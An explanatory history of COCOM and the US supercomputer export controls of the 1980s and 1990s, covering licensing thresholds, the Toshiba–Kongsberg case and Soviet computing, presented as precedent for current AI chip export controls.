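# COCOM and the Supercomputer Export Controls of the 1980s and 1990s as Precedent for AI Chip Controls

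## Export licences, supercomputers and weapons

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated such controls against the communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), an informal body based in Paris. Supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, were controlled because they could be used to design weapons and break codes as well as to forecast the weather. From the 1980s the United States set these controls by computer performance. In the 1990s it measured performance as a calculated speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and regulators repeatedly raised the threshold because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar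 Arrangement, COCOM's voluntary successor, agreed on a different measure.

### How an exporter gets a licence

Computers are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. American law lets the President control exports of such items, and the Commerce Department runs the system day to day under the Export Administration Regulations. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can object to a sale. An exporter works through five questions.

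1. Is the item on the control list? The list describes goods by their technical characteristics. For computers in the 1990s the one that mattered most was the MTOPS figure.
2. Where is it going? A computer that can go freely to Canada may need a licence for China.
3. Who will operate it? This is the end user, who may be several resellers away from the manufacturer.
4. What will the end user do with it? Regulators call this the end use.
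5. Do the answers call for an individual licence, or does a licence exception cover the sale?

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, describes a licence exception as an authorisation to ship an item that would otherwise need a licence, provided that the exporter certifies in the export documents that the sale meets all the criteria.

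Under the American rules of January 1996, whether a computer sale to China needed an individual licence depended partly on the end user. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military or weapons-related customers, and computers above 7,000 MTOPS to any Chinese customer. A 5,000-MTOPS computer could therefore go to a civilian customer without one, and the exporter had to work out which kind of customer it had. The General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, criticised this arrangement in *Export Controls* (1998) because the information needed to tell a civilian buyer from a military one in China is sometimes available only to the US government.

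Congress partly reversed the arrangement in November 1997. Exporters now had to tell the Commerce Department about any planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and the government had ten days to object. Commerce sent each notice to Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency within 24 hours, according to the text of the rule published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. If one of the departments objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

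Commerce rarely refused a licence outright. GAO found that exporters filed 459 applications for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995. Commerce approved 395 and denied one, and exporters withdrew the rest. Two years later, under the looser rules, Commerce approved 42 of 125 applications and denied six. In *Senate Hearing 105-871*, the chairman put the fall in licences at almost 90 percent, which matches GAO's count. The number of denials is a poor measure of what the system stopped, since an exporter who expects a refusal can withdraw or never apply.

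A licence may carry conditions. For the most powerful machines, these could amount to a safeguard plan, with restricted access to the computer and inspection of its logs. After delivery, US officials may also carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that the computer is where the exporter said it would be. The visit can detect physical diversion of the machine to a forbidden user, but it reveals little about how the machine is used. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner can easily hide what a computer is doing, and that finding out would take experts, money and an intrusive search of its internal data.

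Whether a control is worth having also depends on foreign availability and controllability. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion audit with the same main title, takes its definition of foreign availability from the Export Administration Act of 1979: controlled destinations can get the item without restriction from outside the United States, in enough quantity and of good enough quality to make the control ineffective. Controllability is broader, and means whether governments and firms can keep a class of computer from a buyer with the money and effort they are willing to spend. A computer can be hard to control even without foreign availability. If American firms sell thousands of a model through resellers around the world, a determined buyer may obtain one even though no foreign company makes anything like it. Commerce argued in 1998 that foreign availability was a Cold War concept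 and too narrow for a global market, but GAO replied that it was still in the statute and still relevant.

### From vector machines to clusters

Before the 1990s, licensing computer exports was fairly simple. McLoughlin and Fergusson recall that the world had only a few supercomputers, that American firms made almost all of them, and that they ran at speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS.

The typical supercomputer of 1980 was a vector machine. A scalar processor performs one operation per instruction, so it needs 64 add instructions to add two columns of 64 numbers. A vector processor adds the columns with a single instruction, streaming the pairs of numbers through its circuits one after another. This design suits physics simulations, such as those of airflow or explosions, because they repeat the same arithmetic at thousands of points in space. The best-known vector machine was the Cray-1,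 which the Minnesota company Cray Research introduced in 1976. The company designed the processor specially, and customers depended heavily on it for maintenance and software.

A parallel computer instead gets its speed from many processors working at the same time on parts of a problem, which programmers have divided up for them. GAO points out that the gain comes mostly from the number of processors, and no single one has to be exceptional. By the 1990s many designs used the same microprocessors as personal computers and scientific workstations, sometimes thousands in one machine. To make a cluster, a builder links separate, ordinary computers with a network and software so that they work on one problem. Clusters greatly reduced the cost of high-performance computing.

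Computers that divide work among many processors lose time when those processors have to communicate. In an airflow simulation, the air over one part of a wing pushes on the air over the next, so the processors must keep exchanging results, and they sit idle while data cross the network. Trying millions of possible keys against a coded message is much easier to divide, because each trial is independent of the others. Two computers with the same theoretical speed can therefore differ widely in how much work they get done, depending largely on the problem and the skill of the programmers.

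The practical difference for export enforcement was that owners could expand a parallel machine after delivery by adding processor boards or swapping in faster chips. On some models, they could do so without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. A buyer could in theory import a computer below the licensing threshold and quietly expand it past the threshold. When GAO asked federal agencies for cases, they produced no evidence that any country of concern had done this with an American machine.

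### What weapons programmes computed

The first two electronic digital computers, the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, were built for the Allied war effort in the 1940s, and the American military paid for much of the early research that followed. By the late 1990s the US government listed four defence uses for high-performance computers: nuclear weapons, cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), conventional weapons and military operations.

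Codebreakers want fast computers because there is an enormous number of possible keys to try. Aircraft designers use computers to model turbulence they would otherwise study in wind tunnels or in flight. Submarine designers use them to model the sea bed and how sound travels in shallow water. McLoughlin and Fergusson took the following performance levels from two Stanford University studies, from 1995 and 1998.

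| Application | Computer performance (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Design of a joint strike aircraft | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Modelling of the shallow sea bottom for submarine design | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| Simulation of nuclear blasts | 10,457 to 21,125 |
| Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 15,500 to 17,500 |
| Submarine design and shallow-water acoustics | above 21,125 |
| Three-dimensional modelling and shock physics for nuclear weapons | 46,000 to 76,000 |
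| Signal processing for multi-line towed arrays | above 120,000 |

These figures are not minimum requirements. The 1995 study covered only American military applications, and American engineers had good computers. The F-22, the most advanced US fighter of its time, was designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, according to an anecdote that McLoughlin and Fergusson trace to the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. That is less than a quarter of the lowest figure in the table. A programme with slower computers may have to use cruder models and wait longer for results, but it can still produce a weapon.

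The Commerce and Defense departments disagreed about how much computing power mattered militarily. Commerce told GAO that it was a secondary consideration for many military applications, that much of the work ran well enough on low-level machines nobody could control, and that computers were no "choke point" for military production. Defense, in its list of critical technologies, described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare. When GAO asked Commerce for its research, Commerce cited only the 1995 Stanford study. Defense's evidence was also limited, since its officials could not say how particular countries would use such computers to develop missiles or other non-nuclear weapons.

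### The Energy Department study of June 1998

Nuclear weapons were the exception. In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security directed the Energy and Defense Departments to assess the risk of exporting computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, finished its study in June 1998, and both GAO audits report the findings.

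The study concluded that how much a faster computer helps depends on the complexity of the weapon and even more on whether the designers have good test data. A weapons code is a program that calculates how materials behave at extreme temperature and pressure, and designers check it against measurements from real explosions. Without those measurements, its results are doubtful however fast the computer is.

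The effect therefore varied from country to country. A state just starting out could probably build only rudimentary weapons, for which a personal computer was adequate. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. India and Pakistan had exploded devices underground in May 1998, and data from those tests might let them make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia had a long record of tests and stood to gain less, mainly greater confidence that its existing stockpile was reliable.

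China stood to gain most, "particularly in the event of a ban on all nuclear weapons testing". It wanted newer designs and had test data to check its codes against, though from far fewer explosions than Russia or the United States. China had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. A country that cannot test a new warhead has to rely on simulation. McLoughlin and Fergusson also warn that replacing tests with calculations can conceal a country's progress.

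The study came two and a half years after the government relaxed the rules. Scientists at the Energy laboratories had gathered information on these uses before the change, but Commerce said the information played no part in the decision. The Defense Department's half of the assignment was still unfinished on 1 September 1998, partly because Defense had waited until July for information from Commerce. The best official evidence of harm from computer exports concerned one fairly narrow case, a nuclear state that had some test data but could no longer conduct tests.

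### Chronology, 1949 to 2006

Most of these dates come from McLoughlin and Fergusson. GAO covers the 1997 law and the IBM prosecution, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* covers what happened to the IBM machines.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1949 | The United States and its allies set up COCOM. |
| 1984 | The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agree to coordinate sales to other countries. |
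| 1992 | The Commerce Department defines a high-performance computer as one of 195 MTOPS and requires a licence above that level. |
| 1994 | Commerce raises the level to 1,500 MTOPS. COCOM ends. |
| October 1995 | President Clinton announces a broad relaxation of computer controls. |
| January 1996 | New rules sort countries into four tiers. |
| July 1996 | Negotiators conclude the Wassenaar Arrangement. |
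| 1996 | Russia obtains 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading US controls (GAO counts 17). |
| November 1997 | Congress requires advance notice of sales, and visits after delivery, for the riskier destinations. |
| June 1998 | The Energy Department completes its study of nuclear uses. |
| July 1998 | An IBM subsidiary pleads guilty and receives a fine of $8.5 million. |
| May 1999 | A House committee under Christopher Cox publishes its report on technology transfer to China. |
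| September 1999 | Washington and Moscow announce the transfer of the IBM machines to a civilian centre. |
| January 2001 | Clinton says that he favours an end to the computer controls, which a 1997 statute keeps in force. |
| January 2002 | President Bush raises the licensing threshold for China, Russia and similar destinations to 190,000 MTOPS. |
| December 2005 | Wassenaar members adopt a new measure, adjusted peak performance. |
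| January 2006 | The new measure still awaits a change in US regulations. |

People now cite these events because the United States has, since October 2022, required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and the rules again define what is controlled largely by computing performance. A sceptic can point out that an ordinary desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, when eight years earlier a sale of 2,000 MTOPS to a Chinese weapons institute had needed a licence. A defender can reply that clusters defeated the old thresholds because anyone could buy the processors to build them, whereas the new rules control the processors themselves, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Another argument concerns allies. COCOM gave its members a common list and let them block one another's sales, but Wassenaar leaves each government to decide its own licences, so Washington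 has to persuade other chip-making countries to follow its rules on China.

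## How COCOM agreed on a common embargo

COCOM had no treaty or charter and could not punish members that broke its rules. Britain, France and the United States settled the outlines in secret talks and then brought in other governments, several of which doubted that an embargo was legal. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, concluded in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had probably made only an unwritten gentlemen's agreement. COCOM was still secretive in 1984, when *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica) described its cramped offices on the Rue la Boétie, which had no plaque and no entry in the Paris telephone directory. Publicity might have forced some governments to leave because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws.

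The committee began work in early 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to 17. Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and could supply some of the embargoed goods, cooperated informally and sometimes unpredictably.

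### Lists, exceptions and the veto

COCOM kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members seldom argued about weapons or reactors. They argued about the industrial list, which held dual-use items such as jet engines, machine tools and computers, and which had three grades of control:

- List I: members would not sell the item to a communist country unless the committee granted an exception.
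- List II: members could sell it up to an agreed quantity.
- List III: members could sell it, but had to watch how the buyer used it and report the sale to COCOM.

The embargo list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it to 170 in August 1954 and to 118 in July 1958, and it stood at about 150 through most of the 1970s. Two academics reconstructed these numbers from published national lists and interviews, since COCOM published nothing.

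Every decision had to be unanimous, so one government could keep an item off the lists or stop the others from removing it. At one annual review, the members deleted five items, added five that the Americans wanted and failed to agree on five more, all in electronics, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Exceptions also required unanimous agreement, so one objection was enough to block a sale. A French company that wanted to sell an embargoed machine to Poland, for example, applied to its own government, which decided whether to put the request to the committee. Delegates met weekly. Each government considered the machine's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether Poland could get something similar elsewhere. The committee was supposed to answer within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension and further weekly extensions if the applicant wanted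 them.

Objections were rare: of the 1,087 requests in 1977, members approved 836 and rejected 31, and the rest were withdrawn or still pending. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 rejected cases. It was also the slowest to reply, because several departments in Washington had to review each request, and congressional auditors found that some officials did not know the deadlines existed. Yet American exporters received about half of all exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975. American companies led the world in computers, which made up between half and two-thirds of the value of approved exceptions from 1973 to 1977. Europeans accused the United States of hypocrisy. Some suspected that it held up their applications so that American companies could take the business, though OTA thought this suspicion might well be unfounded.

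A government that failed to persuade the others could declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with the sale. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, a government kept an awkward case away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China and took the matter directly to its allies.

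COCOM could not inspect or prosecute companies, so its members handled enforcement. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, from the early 1980s, identified as perhaps the greatest weakness the reliance on exporters to declare controlled goods to their governments, and on governments to bring the cases to Paris. Members had some check on one another's exports through import certificates, in which the buyer's government certified that goods would enter its territory and come under its own export controls. This helped to stop traders from buying a machine for delivery in Belgium and diverting it to Prague, but it could not stop traders who lied about what the machine was.

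### What gave Washington its leverage

In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in economic aid, mainly through the Marshall Plan. Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe that year, counting both imports and exports, came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 American aid had fallen to $2 billion and that trade had grown to nearly $2.5 billion.

Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc could lose American aid, but no president ever cut off aid on those grounds. The act allowed aid to continue where ending it would harm American security. The president could cite an exception approved in COCOM as grounds for that judgment and so avoid punishing an ally.

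American officials knew that their leverage was fading. The Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret staff study, explained that aid had held back the allies' commercial interests without removing them, and that European factories now had surpluses to sell. Denmark complained in 1954 that the allies were giving up Eastern markets while American tariffs kept them out of the United States. When one government held out in Paris, American negotiators tried to isolate it so that it faced the combined judgement of the others. This worked in a number of cases but not all.

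Dependence on American protection also influenced the allies, some more than others. In November 1962 Washington tried to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it expected Britain to refuse in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the NATO order, Italy and Japan also sold pipe, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe-making. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year.

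The American lead in technology lasted longer than the aid. Under US law, a French company that had bought an American item under licence needed American permission to resell it. But this control weakened as Europe and Japan developed comparable products. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract went to a French firm. By then officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo were telling OTA that the Soviet Union could always find another supplier.

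### The stricter embargo on China

COCOM extended its controls to China in 1950, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. After China entered the Korean War, the allies agreed not to sell China some goods that they would still sell to the Soviet Union. They called this gap the "China differential", and in November 1952 they set up a China Committee, ChinCom, to run it. The United States went further and stopped all trade with China.

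The differential could be evaded by shipping goods legally to Eastern Europe and then on to China, and the Department of Commerce reported in 1955 that this was happening with some goods. It also found that Japan, which had traded heavily with China before the war, was using exceptions and loopholes to sell there. The department predicted that the allies would jointly push to relax the China rules once tensions in Asia eased.

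Britain led the push to relax controls on trade with China. By 1957 it was increasingly using the exceptions procedure, and Washington offered to free some goods if the allies would tighten that procedure, as The Press reported in *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (1957). London considered the offer inadequate. On 30 May the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would in future use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc, and that he expected most other members to follow (Hansard, 1957). ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body that year, while the United States kept its own full embargo.

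The United States had used its veto to block a relaxation of the rule in the committee for more than three years, but the veto gave it no way to make Britain keep applying the rule.

### How computers were divided into fast and slow

By the 1970s European companies wanted to sell computers in the East, and the allies bargained over how fast those machines could be. Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, argues from British and American archives that to keep Britain in COCOM, Washington let it sell its slower models but strictly controlled faster ones. The United States had made a similar concession around 1967. According to Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010), allied pressure led it to allow sales of production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe, shortly before Soviet planners chose to rely on foreign designs.

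American thinking then moved away from controlling finished machines. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the West should control the knowledge needed to design and manufacture advanced products. It also wanted to restrict computers in ordinary commercial use, because it believed they taught a society to exploit advanced technology. The allies objected that their laws let them control equipment but not "know-how". Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which uses COCOM to warn about the growth of today's controls on China, treats the Bucy report as one reason the American controls kept expanding. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even common personal computers.

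COCOM's members drew up a computer list in 1976 and did not complete another major revision until July 1984, as *Allies Curb Computers for Soviet* reported at the time. By then the list was badly out of date. The Apple II went on sale in 1977, but American exporters needed a licence to sell it to the Soviet bloc until the new rules took effect in January 1985.

The 1984 agreement divided computers by "processing data rate", a calculated speed in millions of bits per second and a forerunner of MTOPS. Machines with little memory and a rate below 2 million bits per second needed no licence (Lachica, 1985, *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*). Each government could approve sales of machines rated between 5 and 15 million on its own, reporting them to COCOM every month. The export ceiling rose by half, to 48 million. According to the news report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology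 Exports to Soviet Bloc*, this would probably allow exports of some of IBM's mid-sized business machines.

In return for the higher ceiling, the Americans got controls on products that the 1976 list had missed. Members agreed to restrict "superminis", powerful computers smaller than a mainframe that could help design semiconductors or run military command systems. They also controlled the most advanced software for the first time, according to *Allies Agree to Restrict Computer Sales to East Bloc*. The Commodore 64 and Apple IIe could be exported freely, but the Apple Macintosh and IBM PC-AT could not, even though any Western customer could buy them in a shop.

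### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of COCOM's rules involved machine tools. Noisy propellers make submarines easier to find, and quieter propellers need blades with precise, complex curves. Cutting those curves requires a milling machine that can control its movement along several axes at once. COCOM banned selling the most capable of these machines to the Soviet Union.

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight such machines. Four could control nine axes at once and four could control five. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the numerical controllers that guided the cutting tools. Toshiba Machine worked through two trading companies, Itochu and Wako, and employees at all three knew the sale was illegal. The export application described a large vertical lathe,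 and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry did not notice the deception.

An employee of Wako told the American government about the delivery at the end of 1986. The Pentagon investigated and informed Japan in March 1987. Lind and Mastanduno instead trace the discovery to American intelligence analysts, who noticed unexpectedly advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987. In both accounts, the discovery came years after the delivery, and COCOM's licensing procedure played no part in it.

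Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine in April 1987 and arrested two executives in May. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen and gave the two men suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The chairman and president of Toshiba itself resigned, and Japan's trade minister went to Washington to apologise. American politicians wanted much harsher punishment. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with hammers in public, and Congress imposed sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg. Toshiba lobbied heavily against the sanctions, arguing with some success that it and its subsidiary Toshiba Machine were separate companies.

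It is still hard to establish how much quieter the machines made Soviet submarines. The Pentagon concluded that the machines had contributed to a recent, rapid improvement. Duncan Hunter, the congressman who led the attack on Toshiba, claimed that the distance at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones had fallen by half, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines at a cost of $30 billion. He blamed the whole loss on this one sale.

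Records attributed to the Norwegian police make that doubtful. They list Kongsberg controllers sold to the Soviet Union with French, West German and Italian machine tools from the mid-1970s onwards. Three French machines with four or five axes went to the Baltic Shipyard in 1975 and 1976 for work on propellers. The same yard later received the eight Toshiba machines. If the list is accurate, Soviet engineers had been making propellers with Western equipment for years before Toshiba's first delivery. The nine-axis machines may still have produced better blades. But propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise, and neither the Pentagon's conclusion nor Hunter's figure separates the effect of the Toshiba machines from other causes.

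The Norwegian investigation also exposed sales by the French toolmaker Forest-Liné, and French authorities arrested four of its executives. A scandal that began with one company was now evidence that several members enforced the embargo poorly.

### The list cuts and the end of COCOM

In January 1988 the members met at Versailles and agreed to control fewer products and police them better. Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* that the members would lift controls on some simpler computers and spend more money and time on enforcement. The next year the American commerce secretary, Robert Mosbacher, defended a wider release of personal computers from the controls. According to Physics Today (1989), he argued that it would help a successful industry and strengthen the remaining controls by removing ones that scientists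 and businessmen thought futile.

The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) proposed eight tests for deciding when a computer had become a commodity, and a product had to meet six of them. The tests included worldwide production of at least a million, a price below $25,000, makers in at least two countries outside COCOM and a volume of less than one cubic metre. Personal computers built around Intel's 80286 chip easily qualified. The subpanel thought governments could not control such products and would damage the credibility of export controls by trying. It wanted to keep controls on supercomputers, which sellers and governments could still trace after delivery.

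By 1990, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. The White House proposed removing 30 of the 120 categories on the industrial list and narrowing 13 more, because a Pentagon review had found that most of the controlled goods had little strategic value. From July, companies could seek licences for computers with data rates of up to 1,000 million bits per second, about 20 times the 1984 ceiling. Tech Monitor reported that Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which had promised to prevent re-export, could hope for machines twice as fast.

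In May 1991 the members replaced the industrial list with a much shorter "Core List", which took effect on 1 September. According to Tech Monitor, this cut half of the remaining items, after a cut of a third the year before. The new list left out most 32-bit microprocessors and all dynamic memory chips, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. Supercomputers stayed under control. The White House said that the technology in most American computer exports had spread too widely to control, and that the members had kept controls on technology that preserved the Western military advantages seen in the Gulf War.

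The Soviet Union dissolved that December, and COCOM lost the adversary it had been created to contain. In 1992 the members agreed to bring the former Soviet states into their discussions. They wanted to draw Russia into the world economy, and an embargo designed against it hindered that. Ending COCOM would also remove a long-standing source of friction between Washington and its allies. The members disbanded COCOM on 31 March 1994 but kept many of the restrictions in their national laws until the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced them in 1996.

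## What the embargo did to Soviet computing

COCOM's members wanted to hold back the Soviet armed forces, and the Soviet Union finished the Cold War far behind the West in computing. That alone does not show that the embargo caused the lag. Soviet agents obtained Western computers despite the embargo, and Soviet factories copied several of them. Yet by 1990 the gap between the fastest Soviet and Western machines was wider than in the mid-1960s.

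### Western computers in Soviet hands

Some Western computers reached the Soviet Union legally. The Ford administration let the American company Control Data sell several Cyber computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), the earlier of the two Stanford studies. The US government also approved computers for Soviet air traffic control and for the Kama River truck plant. Presidents Carter and Reagan later cancelled several sales of powerful machines in response to Soviet human rights policy and the invasion of Afghanistan.

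The Soviet Union also stole technology on a large scale. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents worldwide were working on this, according to figures Lind and Mastanduno collected from earlier accounts. About 60 of them worked from the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 from the embassy in Tokyo.

Western governments learned much of this from the Farewell documents, which a former engineer in Directorate T supplied. The Pentagon used them to calculate the effect of the thefts, and concluded that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. His figure included information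 agents collected openly, so it overstates the share they stole. Another CIA official, Jan Herring, said that the Soviet Union had illegally acquired hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment for designing and making chips. The Pentagon was pressing for stricter controls at the time, and evidence of heavy losses helped its case.

The best-known computer smuggling case involved a VAX-11/782, a two-processor minicomputer made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worth between $1.5 million and $2 million. Smugglers shipped it from the United States to South Africa and then sent it on in large containers, some through West Germany and some through Sweden. Officials seized it in late 1983, shortly before it was due to leave for the Soviet Union. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put it on public display and said it would have helped Soviet factories make more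 accurate and destructive weapons. Five years later another group tried and failed to smuggle out a newer model, the VAX 8800. American wiretaps recorded some of those involved considering whether to settle for the single-processor version.

Court cases and press conferences mostly cover smugglers who failed, and a VAX was only a supermini, much slower than a Cray. The record looks different for supercomputers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart write that during the Cold War there were "few examples" of countries of concern covertly acquiring and using Western high-performance computers. They call the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

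A successful theft may leave no trace, so a short list of known cases is weak evidence by itself. But Russian scientists gave a similar account after the Cold War. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) reports that Soviet users had to rely almost exclusively on domestic machines. Three of its five authors were Russian, and one of them, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper also explains why supercomputers were easy to track. In the early 1990s Cray Research had just over 300 of its main models installed worldwide. Each model came from a single company, which knew where its machines were because installing one took considerable effort.

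### The copies of IBM and DEC machines

In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to build the ES series, computers that worked like the System/360, IBM's main family of business and scientific machines. Engineers took IBM computers apart to learn how they worked, starting with a 360/40 that reportedly came in through Poland in suitcases. They based a later ES model on IBM's 370/145. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989) describes the ES machines as "functional duplicates". A functional duplicate carries out the same instructions as the original, so it can run the same programs even if its circuits are different.

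Two decades of copying produced working computers. The ES-1087.20, a late model with two processors, reached 15 million instructions per second (MIPS) on one standard test and 4.5 MIPS on economic calculations. A government commission recommended it for series production in 1988, according to computer-museum.ru's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. About four years later, Western factories were mass-producing single chips rated at 50 to 200 MIPS. Such ratings depend heavily on the test, but the choice of test can't explain a difference this large.

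Soviet ministries copied DEC's smaller computers too. Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott found that most of the mini- and microcomputers on local networks in Soviet research institutes used the instruction set of DEC's PDP-11. Some networks also used DEC's communication protocols. Bulgaria, which made much of the bloc's scientific equipment, built array processors that closely resembled those of Floating Point Systems, an Oregon company. Array processors speed up repetitive arithmetic for a larger host computer.

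For their fastest computers, Soviet designers borrowed ideas but did not clone whole machines. The El'brus computers came from the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow, the leading Soviet designer of fast computers. *The institute of precision mechanics and computer technology and the El'brus family* finds that the first two models were strongly influenced by the American company Burroughs but also had many original features.

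Soviet industry could not reproduce the Western chip factory. Goodman, Levin and colleagues report that it never achieved large-scale, reliable production of chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns. Such chips held about 30,000 transistors, while Western manufacturers were putting well over a million on one chip. Soviet factories had still not produced a microprocessor as dense as Intel's 386, introduced in 1985, despite the stolen equipment and help from American and West German firms in building the most advanced Soviet chip plant.

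Lind and Mastanduno take their explanation from two historians. Chris Miller argues that copying itself kept the Soviet Union behind, because Western technology had advanced by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a production line. Philip Hanson found a similar dependence in the chemical industry, where managers of imported plants did not learn to work without the supplier. At one plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times anticlockwise.

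### The gap in high-performance machines

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was not far behind in computing. The BESM-6, which the Moscow institute developed in 1964, ran at 1 MIPS and came close to the world standard for computers of its generation. Soviet factories built about 200 of them before production stopped around 1977.

Nothing had replaced the BESM-6 by 1989, when Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott still described it as the backbone of Soviet scientific computing. The institute that designed it did not begin extended production of another publicly acknowledged large scientific computer until the El'brus-1 in 1979. Goodman and his colleagues attributed the delay to over-ambitious designs that were hard to manufacture, and to changes of leadership. They estimated that 10 to 50 El'brus-1s were in use, and three or four of the faster El'brus-2s. To win over BESM-6 users, the institute designed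 a special El'brus processor that could run their old programs. They suspected that many sites used this processor more than any other.

The table compares the peak speeds of the main machines in megaflops (millions of floating-point operations per second) or gigaflops (billions). The figures come from Goodman, Levin and colleagues, from the Stanford study, and from Wolcott's dissertation on the Soviet projects, *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993).

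| Machine | Year | Processors | Peak speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 (US) | 1976 | 1 | 160 megaflops | commercial product |
| El'brus-2 (USSR) | 1985 | 10 | 94 megaflops | series production |
| MKP (USSR) | 1990 | 2 | 1 gigaflops | prototype |
| Cray Y-MP C90 (US) | 1991 | 16 | 16 gigaflops | commercial product |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 (US) | 1991 | up to 1,024 | up to 128 gigaflops | commercial product |
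| Elektronika SSBIS, the "Red Cray" (USSR) | 1992 | 2 | 500 megaflops | prototype |
| El'brus-3 (USSR/Russia) | 1992 | up to 16 | 8.96 gigaflops | near prototype |

The El'brus-2 had a lower peak speed than a Cray released nine years earlier. One Soviet machine in series production, the PS-2100 of 1988, had a higher rated speed. With up to 640 processors, it could carry out 1.5 billion instructions per second, but that figure is for 32-bit operations, and much scientific work needs the greater precision of 64 bits.

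The gap was wider than peak speeds suggest because Soviet factories produced so few fast machines. Wolcott estimated how much computing power the bloc's high-performance machines added to Soviet science each year from 1980 to 1992. The total never exceeded about 1.2 gigaflops, even including array processors from Bulgaria and East Germany. A single Cray Y-MP C90 had more than ten times that. Soviet scientists also lacked reliable disk storage, spare parts and even printer paper. The main research network's link between Moscow and Novosibirsk ran at 2,400 bits per second and was available about nine hours a day.

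The weapons programmes may have suffered much less. Wolcott accepts that Soviet designers may have had enough computing power for selected priorities such as nuclear weapons and space missions, because mathematicians worked hard on methods suited to slow machines. The 1994 paper describes those methods as very successful. The Russians who wrote it had professional pride at stake, but the Energy Department's later finding that good test data matters more than a fast computer makes their claim plausible. If they were right, the shortage hurt civilian science more than the weapons laboratories that most worried COCOM's members.

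### Central planning and the embargo

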